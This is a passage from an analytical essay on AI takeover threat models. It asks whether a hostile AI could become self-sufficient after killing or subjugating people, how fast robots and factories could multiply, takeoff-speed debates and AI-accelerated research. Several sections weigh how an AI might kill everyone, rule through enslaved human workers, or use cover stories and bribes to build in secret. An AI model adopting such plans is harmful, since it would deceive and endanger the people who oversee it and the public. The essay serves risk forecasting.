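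How fast the robots would have to multiply depends heavily on how many there are at the start. Suppose the AI needs ten million, at the low end of Cotra's guess for the number of people who now sustain AI. Growing from two robots to ten million takes about 22 doublings, so the number would have to double roughly every 15 months to get there before the solar panels reached the end of their rated life. If 10,000 robots survived, ten doublings would be enough, and each could take more than two and a half years. Cotra believes that manufacturers are already producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, although she agrees that these are not very useful yet. A small population of AIs might also need far fewer than ten million robots.

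People who have considered such cases still disagree widely. One forum participant doubted that even 10,000 robots could keep an AI going for more than a few years and eventually make new processors. Another replied that the AI would not need new processors for a very long time, because millions of unused chips would be in warehouses and in transit. Before conceding the solar case, the critic had guessed that AIs that had not automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to restart robot production, which is longer than any stock of chips would last. None of them worked through the steps of making a chip.

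Scavenging looks plausible if human-level AI runs on very little hardware and thousands of capable robots survive. It looks more like a desperate gamble if only a handful of robots survive or the AI needs a whole data centre. Heninger's point about practice still applies, because the AI's survival would depend on a procedure it had never carried out in full.

### Could the AI make chips more simply?

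Chips may be easier to make than present methods suggest, because the industry has developed its methods to be cheap rather than simple. The participant who proposed the two robots suggested using electron beams instead of ASML's machines. An electron beam draws a circuit directly onto the wafer. It can draw finer details than extreme ultraviolet light, and the machine is much easier to build, but the process is extremely slow, so companies do not use it for mass production. An AI with no competitors and plenty of time could make up for the slowness by running millions of the machines in warehouses covering square kilometres.

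But millions of machines would take a great deal of electricity and a large robot workforce to build and maintain. The AI would already need to have rebuilt much of industry, and its old processors would have to keep working until the new ones arrived. Besides printing circuits, it would need pure silicon, ultra-pure water, memory and packaging, and for each it would have to run the existing process or find a simpler one. Simpler chips might therefore allow a surviving AI to recover eventually, but it would still need many robots at the start.

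Better software might postpone the problem. One participant expected that by the time AI could kill everyone, it would be improving so quickly that a few more doublings in efficiency, perhaps taking weeks or months, would give it all the ability it lacked. It could then do more with the processors it had. But those processors would still wear out, and Cotra expects AIs to run out of purely software improvements eventually.

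### Could it keep some people working?

An AI could avoid most of these difficulties by leaving enough people alive to do the work. One commenter under *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expected this to be the cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency, and thought the AI might keep people around for generations. It would need few robots at first, and the age of its equipment would hardly matter because the factories would keep making replacements.

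The computing power an AI would need depends on how closely it supervised its human workers. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace human workers, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. This arrangement would reduce the need for skilled workers, since the AI would supply the expertise, but directing millions of people would take a great many copies of the AI.

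Lee thinks an AI would also need tens of millions of people. Heninger thought that persuading or enslaving everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI had chosen. The AI would be vulnerable to strikes and sabotage for as long as it relied on these workers.

### Killing, ruling and surviving alone

These arguments concern three things an AI might try to do: kill everyone, rule over people, or survive without them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related distinction between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human control. Evidence that AI could cause one of these does not show that it could cause another. Extinction is especially hard to cause, because people live in many places and some may adapt to almost any disaster.

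Killing everyone does not in itself require the AI to be self-sufficient. It could release a weapon and then shut down when the power failed. But it might have to keep running for a while to find the survivors. According to The Sociable's report on work by the American research institute RAND, an AI that started a pandemic would then need to reach isolated communities. RAND's requirements for a true extinction threat include the ability to operate without human maintainers.

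To rule over people, an AI needs their obedience, and it can leave them to run the power stations and chip factories. Cotra thinks AIs might keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work. An AI would need to be fully self-sufficient only if it had to survive without people.

The order in which an AI pursues these aims determines what could go wrong for it. If it kills everyone first, nobody can fight back, but it has to rebuild industry before its equipment fails. If it becomes self-sufficient first, its supplies are safe, but people have the whole construction period to discover its intentions and stop it. It could also take control first and then have people build the robots that will replace them. It would then be most exposed while gaining power, and people may lose their last chance to stop it years before it could survive without them.

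An AI might still kill people before it was ready to do without them if waiting seemed more dangerous. One possible motive, given in *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. The AI would have to weigh that risk, and the risk of people shutting it down, against the chance that its own machines would fail. If it controlled people closely enough to prevent a rival, it would have much less reason to hurry.

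An AI might also misjudge its position. Another commenter under *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In this scenario, a fairly weak AI seizes computers, communications and power supplies without thinking far ahead, and does enormous damage. Later, it needs maintenance and finds nobody left to do it. Heninger's argument gives no reason to expect restraint from such an AI, because it applies only to an AI that understands how much it depends on people.

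## How fast could robots replace human industry?

Without replicators that double every hour, an AI that wanted to do without people would have to wait for robots and factories to multiply. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use the title phrase for this process, in which machines that build more machines cause rapid growth in physical production. They note that a faster industrial explosion would let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to takeover depend on the AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

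### People under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar expect the first gains to come from AI directing human workers, because AI will probably be good at planning before anyone can build a good general-purpose robot. Cotra and Lee discuss a similar arrangement, in a society of cameras and earpieces.

They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The best manual workers produce perhaps twice as much as the average, and the best firms about three times as much. The number of manual workers might also double as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying these factors gives twelve, which they round to ten.

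The estimate assumes that AI could bring every worker and firm up to the level of the best. Some of the best firms may just have better machines, which advice can't supply. The gain would also happen only once, because people can only work so efficiently. The AI would depend on people throughout this stage.

### Robot factories that copy themselves

In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. Many factories would make parts for machines that make other machines. Together they could reproduce the whole system, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double about once a year at first. They assume today's physical technology, plus AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

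Davidson and Hadshar start from US manufacturing in 2022, when the value that manufacturers produced was about half the value of their factories and equipment. If all of it had gone into new factories and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. This calculation ignores wages, which are roughly half of the costs, but it also ignores that automated factories could run day and night. They think better management by AI could then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

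The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as the average worker would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, which would be enormously expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimated doubling time to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would make design and management cheaper.

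The two methods' agreement on a year is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on rough guesses about how far to adjust the first estimate down from two years and the second up from five months. The true figure could easily be several months or several years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a doubling time of months is possible even if robots have to pay for their own expansion, and that outside investors could speed up growth further.

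### Falling costs and the return of nanotechnology

The doublings should get faster, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Economists call this an experience curve. If robots and the machines that make them cost half as much to produce, the same factories can make twice as many in a year, so the doubling time halves.

The number of times an industry must double its production to halve its costs varies widely. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collected, chemical producers needed between one and ten doublings. The economy as a whole needs about three, while computer chips needed only a fifth of one. They found no trustworthy data for robots and assume one to five doublings.

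A commenter on *The industrial explosion* objected that the curves should differ for more intelligent producers, which would make this estimate too slow. If so, the size of the error depends on how many experiments a superintelligence would need.

Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, so Davidson and Hadshar expect the growing industry to make its machines smaller and smaller. This leads to the third stage, nanotechnology, with doubling times of days or weeks. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill call this stage atomically precise manufacturing, which Drexler proposed.

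The estimate of days or weeks is based on how quickly animal populations can double. Fruit flies are the fast case, and rats, which can double their numbers in about six weeks, are the cautious one. Some bacteria multiply much faster, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could build all the machines of a modern economy.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI makes nanotechnology almost at once. In the scenario described here, nanotechnology comes after years of building factories, power stations and robots in plain view. The order matters more to what people would see than whether each doubling takes hours or days.

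One reason to expect this order, according to Davidson and Hadshar, is that some research may have to wait for industry to build more equipment for experiments. Davidson thinks AI could skip the robots. If it did, the visible stage might never happen.

### What robot makers produce now

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly robot production could grow from existing factories if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They leave out robots that build robots and assume that human engineers and managers remain in charge, so their figures mostly describe the period before Davidson and Hadshar's second stage.

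| Type of robot | Number made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time across all five types is about three years. Humanoids are growing much faster, but from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière think this trend is probably unusual because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

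Newer figures show that humanoid production is still growing quickly, though estimates of the total differ. *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, reports one research firm's count of 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, which is a doubling about every six months. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim of more than 40,000 from China alone. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, in Global Times, reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 in total by September.

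Few humanoid robots are replacing workers yet. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* quotes an official of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) as saying that carmakers were testing them in ones, twos or dozens. Ordinary industrial robots do far more work, but their numbers are growing slowly. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports five million in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate, the number would double in about eight years.

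If demand jumped, robot makers would first need more factories. Denain and Rivière think building one would take six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Finding workers would be a smaller problem. Making ten million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

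Precision gearboxes would be the first part to run short. Robot joints need them because electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a gearbox trades speed for force. The world makes about three million of one important type each year, and a typical humanoid needs six. Even if every one went into humanoids, makers could produce only 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the 2025 output.

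Suppliers can raise that limit, since gearboxes are much easier to make than computer chips. If demand jumped hugely at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

### How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

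*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) covers the whole economy instead of one product. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, examines how quickly industry could grow once AI can do all the work people do. He uses input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from the others.

To illustrate the method, suppose a factory costs $70 million and produces $100 million of goods a year. It spends $50 million of that on materials and power and $10 million on replacing worn-out machines. The remaining $40 million can pay for more factories, so the business can grow by 40/70, or about 57%, a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in about 15 months.

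Binder does the same for about 400 American industries at once. If x is a list of what every industry produces in a year, the goods must balance:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is the materials and services the industries use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Binder finds the highest g at which the industries can supply all of one another's needs, with nothing going to consumers.

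In the full results, published in Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the economy would double in 1.1 years with free labour and today's working hours. Paying for robots and computers lengthens this only to 1.2 years, and making both ten times more expensive lengthens it to 2.1. The price of robots has so little effect because they are cheap compared with the work they do. A $30,000 humanoid that worked nonstop in place of a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Most of the investment has to go into buildings, machinery and metal.

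Other assumptions matter more. If factories ran around the clock, stopping only for ordinary maintenance, the doubling time would be just under 11 months. Construction delays and more expensive mining and energy raise it to 1.2 years, and letting people consume part of the output raises it to about 2.2 years. With the same adjustments but today's working hours, it would be about three years. "Roughly annual" doubling is therefore a fair summary if industry puts nearly all its output into growth, but probably too fast for an economy that also has to satisfy consumers.

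Binder's calculation also assumes that the economy already makes the right mix of goods, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to the right mix, using energy production as the best single measure of progress. If half of output is reinvested, work continues around the clock and construction delays last half a year, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

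Binder's model makes Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain look optimistic. In the model, doubling the energy supply takes more than four years even with robots doing all the work, while Davidson and Hadshar expect better-managed people to produce ten times as much physical output within a few years. Both could be right if better management also saved a great deal of energy, but Davidson and Hadshar don't show that it would.

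In Binder's model, robots multiply faster than power stations. If factories work continuously, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder considers this broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's estimates for the early years.

These results are estimates of how fast growth could be if AI could replace all labour and investors wanted as much growth as possible, not of how likely that is. The person who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on a forum made the same criticism. This distinction perhaps matters less for an AI takeover than for an economic forecast, because an AI could choose to put everything into growth once it had gained control of industry.

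### From one million robots to one billion

The speed of a robot build-up depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024. That would take ten years if each doubling took one year, and thirty years if each took three, which is close to the present average for robot output.

If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, and the first takes a year, the second takes 0.8 years, the third 0.64, and so on. Ten doublings then take (1 − 0.8^10)/(1 − 0.8), or about 4.5 years. Davidson and Hadshar's method gives a reduction of about 20% if costs halve every three doublings.

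| Reduction in time at each doubling | Total if the first takes one year | Total if the first takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 30 years |
| 10% | 6.5 years | 19.5 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 13.4 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 6 years |

The 50% row is the fastest case in Davidson and Hadshar's range, where costs halve at every doubling. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would take only 17 hours, which is faster than fruit flies multiply and surely too fast for anything like a present-day factory. Setting a minimum doubling time hardly changes the total, though. If no doubling could take less than two weeks, the whole process would still take little more than two years, because the first few doublings take most of the time. In the 20% case, the first three take more than half of the 4.5 years.

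An AI might need far fewer than a billion robots, perhaps only ten million, which is the low end of Cotra's guess for how many people now sustain AI. Growing from one million robots to ten million would take about 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years if each doubling took one year and ten years if each took three. But the world doesn't yet have a million humanoids. It might by about 2030 if demand jumped soon, based on Denain and Rivière's figures.

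Even if robots could assemble other robots very quickly, they might have to wait for factories to make enough parts and materials. The last doubling in the example adds about 500 million robots. If each had 20 precision gearboxes, that doubling would require ten billion gearboxes, roughly 600 times what the world now makes in a year.

### What could make it faster?

Converting existing factories could save some time. Car plants already have the space, power and workers to assemble large machines. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months, and Denain and Rivière think six to ten months is realistic for similar conversions in the United States. A new plant takes two years or more. A converted car plant would still need gearboxes, however.

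Governments can also give a product priority, as they did in wartime. US fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8 a year during it. From several such cases, Denain and Rivière estimate that a comparable push could cut the doubling time for well-established types of robot to 10 to 16 months. If that pace held, the ten doublings in the example would take about 8 to 13 years instead of 30. However, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, even with massive government funding.

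Automated factories could also use different methods. Today's manufacturers try to save labour, but they would have little reason to once it was nearly free. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers more labour-intensive methods and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With these and similar changes, his central estimate for the maximum growth rate is a doubling every four to eight months.

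A hostile AI might also be able to scrap more of the existing buildings and machines for parts. Binder's model of the transition keeps people's living standards at least at their present level. In that model, scrapping would save only a few months, partly because most of the buildings and machines are producing things people need. An AI that had already taken control would not have to leave those alone, but much of the stock would still be of little use to it because a great deal of it is housing.

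### What could make it slower?

Mining is a minor obstacle because it accounts for only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that copper mines would need two or three times as much equipment per tonne as the best deposits ran out, which would barely slow growth. Oil is a bigger obstacle because making the economy four times larger with present methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Industry would have to switch to electricity from other sources.

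Binder estimates a doubling time of about a year and a half with either solar or nuclear power, not counting construction delays and consumption. His solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage. A commenter under *The AI Industrial Explosion* said this was not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so growth on solar power alone would probably be slower.

Another commenter there thought advanced chips might be the real bottleneck, because chipmaking is extremely complex and new capacity takes a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that chipmakers could allow for the delays by expanding early. But he admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and could have missed a bottleneck within one of his broader industry categories. This is a serious gap in his analysis, because few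 firms can do the hardest steps of chipmaking.

The calculation leaves out permits. Binder expects regulation to cause delays, but thinks a lasting ban would fail because some other state or country would accept the factories and the profits. In July 2026, according to An ninh Thủ đô, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their parts on security grounds. Chinese companies make about 97% of the world's humanoids, so the ban may slow American buyers considerably but do little to slow production in China.

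Teaching robots to do varied work could cause the longest delay. Davidson and Hadshar point out that physical jobs are more varied than AI research, and that recording how people do them is expensive. Some companies bought humanoids in 2025 mainly to collect such data. Binder is more optimistic, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the skills to operate machinery. He notes that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

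If a few tasks could not be automated, people could do them for a while. In Binder's example, humans still have to do one task in 20. If all workers moved to those tasks, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. The remaining human tasks would therefore do little to delay the industrial explosion, but an AI that relied on this economy would still need people.

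## Does a slower physical stage mean a slower AI takeoff?

Robots and factories may take years to multiply, but an AI could improve in the meantime. AI research mostly produces better software, which could run on chips already installed. A slower physical stage would slow takeoff only if the software soon needed more or better hardware.

### Three dates

Accounts of takeover often conflate three dates: when AI systems do most AI research, when people can no longer stop the AI, and when machines no longer need people. In Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario, these dates fall within days or weeks of each other, because the AI needs only about a week to build machines that copy themselves.

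Suppose AI takes over most AI research and becomes superintelligent within months. Without nanotechnology, it might still have to wait years for enough robots to replace people.

People could lose the ability to stop the AI at almost any time during those years, since an AI could take control while people still ran its power stations. They might keep that ability until robots could defend the data centres, or lose it even before AI did most AI research, if a less capable system found another way to gain power.

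### What molecular computers would add

Nanotechnology would affect takeoff directly in one way, by giving the AI much more powerful computers.

Yudkowsky explored this in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts, mostly from late 2008 ("foom" is their word for an AI suddenly improving itself). In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky imagined a world that already had molecular computers, where several teams were racing to copy human brains into software. One team succeeds a day before the others. Its simulated researchers run 10,000 times faster than people, so an hour gives them about a year to work on their own speed. If they become ten times faster, the next hour gives them about ten years, so a one-day lead could be decisive.

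But if the simulated researchers arrived before molecular computers and ran at a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead would give them less than 15 minutes of thought. Yudkowsky agreed that they would then have no special advantage, unless they found some remarkable way to make themselves more intelligent. He thought someone would probably use such powerful computers to create a dangerous AI by brute force before either scenario happened.

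In "Hard Takeoff", another post in the debate, Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect a fast takeoff that do not involve nanotechnology. An AI might take over badly defended computers on the internet or rent large amounts of computing power. Even if 10,000 times more computing power made the AI improve only ten times faster, each later improvement would apply to all the new hardware. Ordinary processors also carry out billions of steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times.

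Yudkowsky's main reason was that an AI could improve the system making the improvements. If a researcher of fixed ability adds m units of progress a year, total progress after t years is mt. If progress also makes the researcher better, so that the rate of progress is m times the amount already achieved, growth becomes exponential. Yudkowsky thought the real process would be even less steady, and too irregular to predict with numbers. It would either die out quickly or accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

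An AI without nanotechnology would therefore lose one large source of computing power but keep the others. How much this matters depends on what better software can do with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two simple possibilities. Let C be an AI's capability, T the computing power used to train it, and A its algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. In the usual model,

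C = A × T

so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T

so better algorithms help only until A equals T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. If T also rose to 1,000, capability would jump to a million.

In the usual model, an intelligence explosion could progress far on existing chips. In the alternative, it would soon need more computers, which molecular machines might supply much faster than chip factories could. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that recent algorithmic advances have helped large training runs more than small ones, though they do not claim that the extreme version of the alternative is true. Leaving out nanotechnology could therefore slow takeoff itself, but nobody knows by how much.

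### Could one project outgrow the world economy?

The 2008 debate was also about whether one project could pull ahead of the rest. In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky pointed out that a company with brilliant software still has to buy chips and electricity. It cannot improve them itself, so much of the benefit of its work goes elsewhere. A group with full molecular nanotechnology could make its own solar cells and computers from common atoms. It could then reinvest all its gains and grow separately from the world economy.

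Yudkowsky illustrated the difference by imagining a modern computer sent back to 1950. Even the Soviet Union probably could not have used it to take over the world, because nobody there could have built the chip factories to make more. A molecular factory with a library of designs might have been enough, since it could copy itself.

Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, without giving any country a sudden military advantage. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts before it could make all of them, and rival countries might be only slightly behind. A country that got self-replicating machines a week early would still have to design weapons or some other means of control.

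Hanson doubted that production would become so local. In "Whither Manufacturing?", he noted that large plants are often cheaper to run. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output tends to grow with its volume, while its cost tends to grow with its surface area. By that rule, a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Small local plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so the best size depends on the product. Hanson added that manufacturers often don't fully know how they achieve their quality, and that fully automated manufacturing might not be possible without full AI.

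In the comments, Hanson said that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needed without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky answered that a clever AI could invent cover stories, pay bribes and order proteins from laboratories without raising alarm. Hanson replied that this required extraordinary intelligence, because an AI only a week old would have to know how to turn a few mail-order proteins into a tiny industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

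Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much useful knowledge one project could produce by itself. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart wanted his researchers to use their tools to build better tools, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating the industry. Hanson concluded that good tools usually need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought AI would be different, partly because AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange improvements, so each would keep most of its own gains and build on them.

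Hanson did not deny that machines able to copy themselves could be dangerous. His earlier mailing-list message, *Social Implications of Nanotech*, considered a local manufacturing plant that could copy itself within a year. The first company or military to have one might gain a large and sudden advantage. The size of that advantage would depend on how costly production had been just before, and its suddenness on how fast the plant could copy itself.

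The time robots take to copy themselves matters to the AI's rivals as well as to the AI. If robots double in number once a year, a rival six months behind still has about 70% as many as the leader. If they double every hour, a rival one day behind has less than a ten-millionth as many.

Hanson has been right about hardware so far, since AI companies still depend on a handful of chipmakers. Yudkowsky's own argument about supply chains also suggests that an AI without nanotechnology would have to trade with the wider economy or take it over, because the AI could not outgrow it. Such an AI might still get far ahead in software, which is what Yudkowsky cared about most.

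### What "slow takeoff" means

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up some of Hanson's arguments in a 2018 post and added others. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, but gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He proposed a definition that people could check against economic statistics. As AI Impacts quotes it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

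Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise the definition would rule out almost nothing, because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles, unless the economy shrinks in the other three years.

Bostrom would have called Christiano's "slow" takeoff "moderate", because Christiano expected the main changes to take only a few years. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for one lasting months or years, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days.

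Christiano's definition is based on economic output, so it partly measures how quickly people and machines can build things. If total output grew as energy production does in Binder's model, doubling in about four years and then in about two, this would be a slow takeoff by that definition even if the AI had become superintelligent in a week.

Economic growth might also give no warning of a takeover. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Another writer argued that the chance to prevent a takeover would probably be gone before growth accelerated, so people shouldn't use growth to judge how much time remains.

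Gradual progress can also speed up sharply near the end. *davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model in which this could happen. Early AIs speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and eventually AIs do nearly all of it. As a simple illustration, suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly and people move to whatever tasks remain. Research then goes twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

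### Why did people come to expect a slower takeoff?

Christiano's arguments do not depend on whether nanotechnology is possible. He expected developers to make AI as useful as they could at every stage, so the first very powerful AI would follow slightly weaker systems that had already changed the world. Human and chimpanzee brains are built on a similar plan, yet humans are far more capable, and Yudkowsky saw this as a hint that a few small changes could produce a sudden leap in ability. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers aim for useful abilities all along and so should find many of the improvements earlier.

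People also didn't need to reject nanotechnology to expect gradual AI progress. Hanson was already arguing for gradual progress in 2008, when both sides in the debate took nanotechnology seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares left nanotechnology out of their book's story but still expect AI to improve very quickly.

In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader said it had moved them towards expecting gradual progress, mainly because of the comparison with chimpanzees. Another found the arguments weaker than expected and moved the other way. The comments suggest that people were weighing arguments about AI rather than about molecular machines, though they are too few to show why a whole field changed its mind.

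A survey could separate the two causes by asking each person how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it, and how long it would take to become self-sufficient. It could then ask for both estimates again, assuming nanotechnology is impossible. If only the time to self-sufficiency grew, doubts about nanotechnology would have little to do with expectations of a slower takeoff. If both grew, many people were probably counting on molecular computers or some other new hardware.

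Steady progress in AI, without unexplained jumps, would support Christiano's view even if someone built a working molecular factory. Such a factory would shorten the physical stage but would not show that AI improves in sudden leaps. Dropping nanotechnology may have led people to expect a slower takeoff, but the arguments for gradual AI progress seem to have been the main reason.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

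Measurements of AI progress in 2026 are more direct evidence about takeoff than forecasts about robots are. One common measure, from METR, is the length of task that an AI can complete about half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Such a test gives little information about a model that can already do nearly every task in it. Good results on neatly defined tasks also don't show how much a model would help with real research.

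AI companies have published some evidence of their own, which Cunningham and colleagues collect. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

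These figures show that the companies are using AI much more, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, an estimate Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

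Cunningham and colleagues ask whether these gains are large enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms

Progress accelerates by itself if the return to research, multiplied by the effect of better algorithms on research effort, is greater than one. The return to research is estimated at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point would therefore have to increase research effort by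 more than about 1/6.5, or 15%.

The actual productivity gain seems to be less than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Each point added about 9% if productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, and about 4% if it only doubled. A gain of 15% a point would have raised productivity more than ninefold.

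The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The fourfold productivity gain would then be enough, but a twofold gain would not. The estimates are also averages over more than a year, and the benefit of each new point is probably rising. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore does not seem to have started, but it could begin soon.

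The speed-up might also be brief. Suppose two parts of the training process use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs to almost nothing. The total only halves, and further progress depends on the other part. Researchers may also need more computing power for experiments, however good their ideas are. In the United States, local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

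Forecasts differ widely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

### Can AI improve quickly but take over slowly?

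A slow physical build-up could follow a fast intelligence explosion, because software might improve enormously while the AI still depended on people. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with AI improving fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work. Such an AI could be far better than people at AI research but still unable to run a mine or a chip factory.

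The two stages would still affect each other. A superintelligence might design better robots or find a way to build nanotechnology, which would shorten the wait for self-sufficiency. A shortage of chips might slow the intelligence explosion and give people more time before they faced a superintelligence.

A long build-up would not necessarily give people a long time to stop the AI, which might already have taken control.

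Slow progress in AI could also lead to a quick takeover. If AI improved gradually over ten or twenty years, companies might build millions of robots and automate most factories for ordinary commercial reasons. If an AI later turned against people, much of the physical work would already be done.

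## Could an AI take power through people, computer networks and institutions?

To take control before robots could replace people, an AI could persuade or pay people to work for it, break into computer networks, or accept authority that people chose to give it. These methods require little new manufacturing, so a slow build-up of robots would not necessarily delay them.

### Could AIs win by outnumbering people?

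In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, calculated that a company could run several hundred million copies of a human-level AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposed that AIs about as capable as people were working together to overthrow humanity. He considered only whether they could win, not why they might want to.

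His numbers come from a report by Cotra on the computing power needed to train a human-level AI and to run it. Karnofsky assumed about 10^30 calculations for training, and 10^14 calculations a second for each running copy. The computers that trained the AI could then run it for a total of

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

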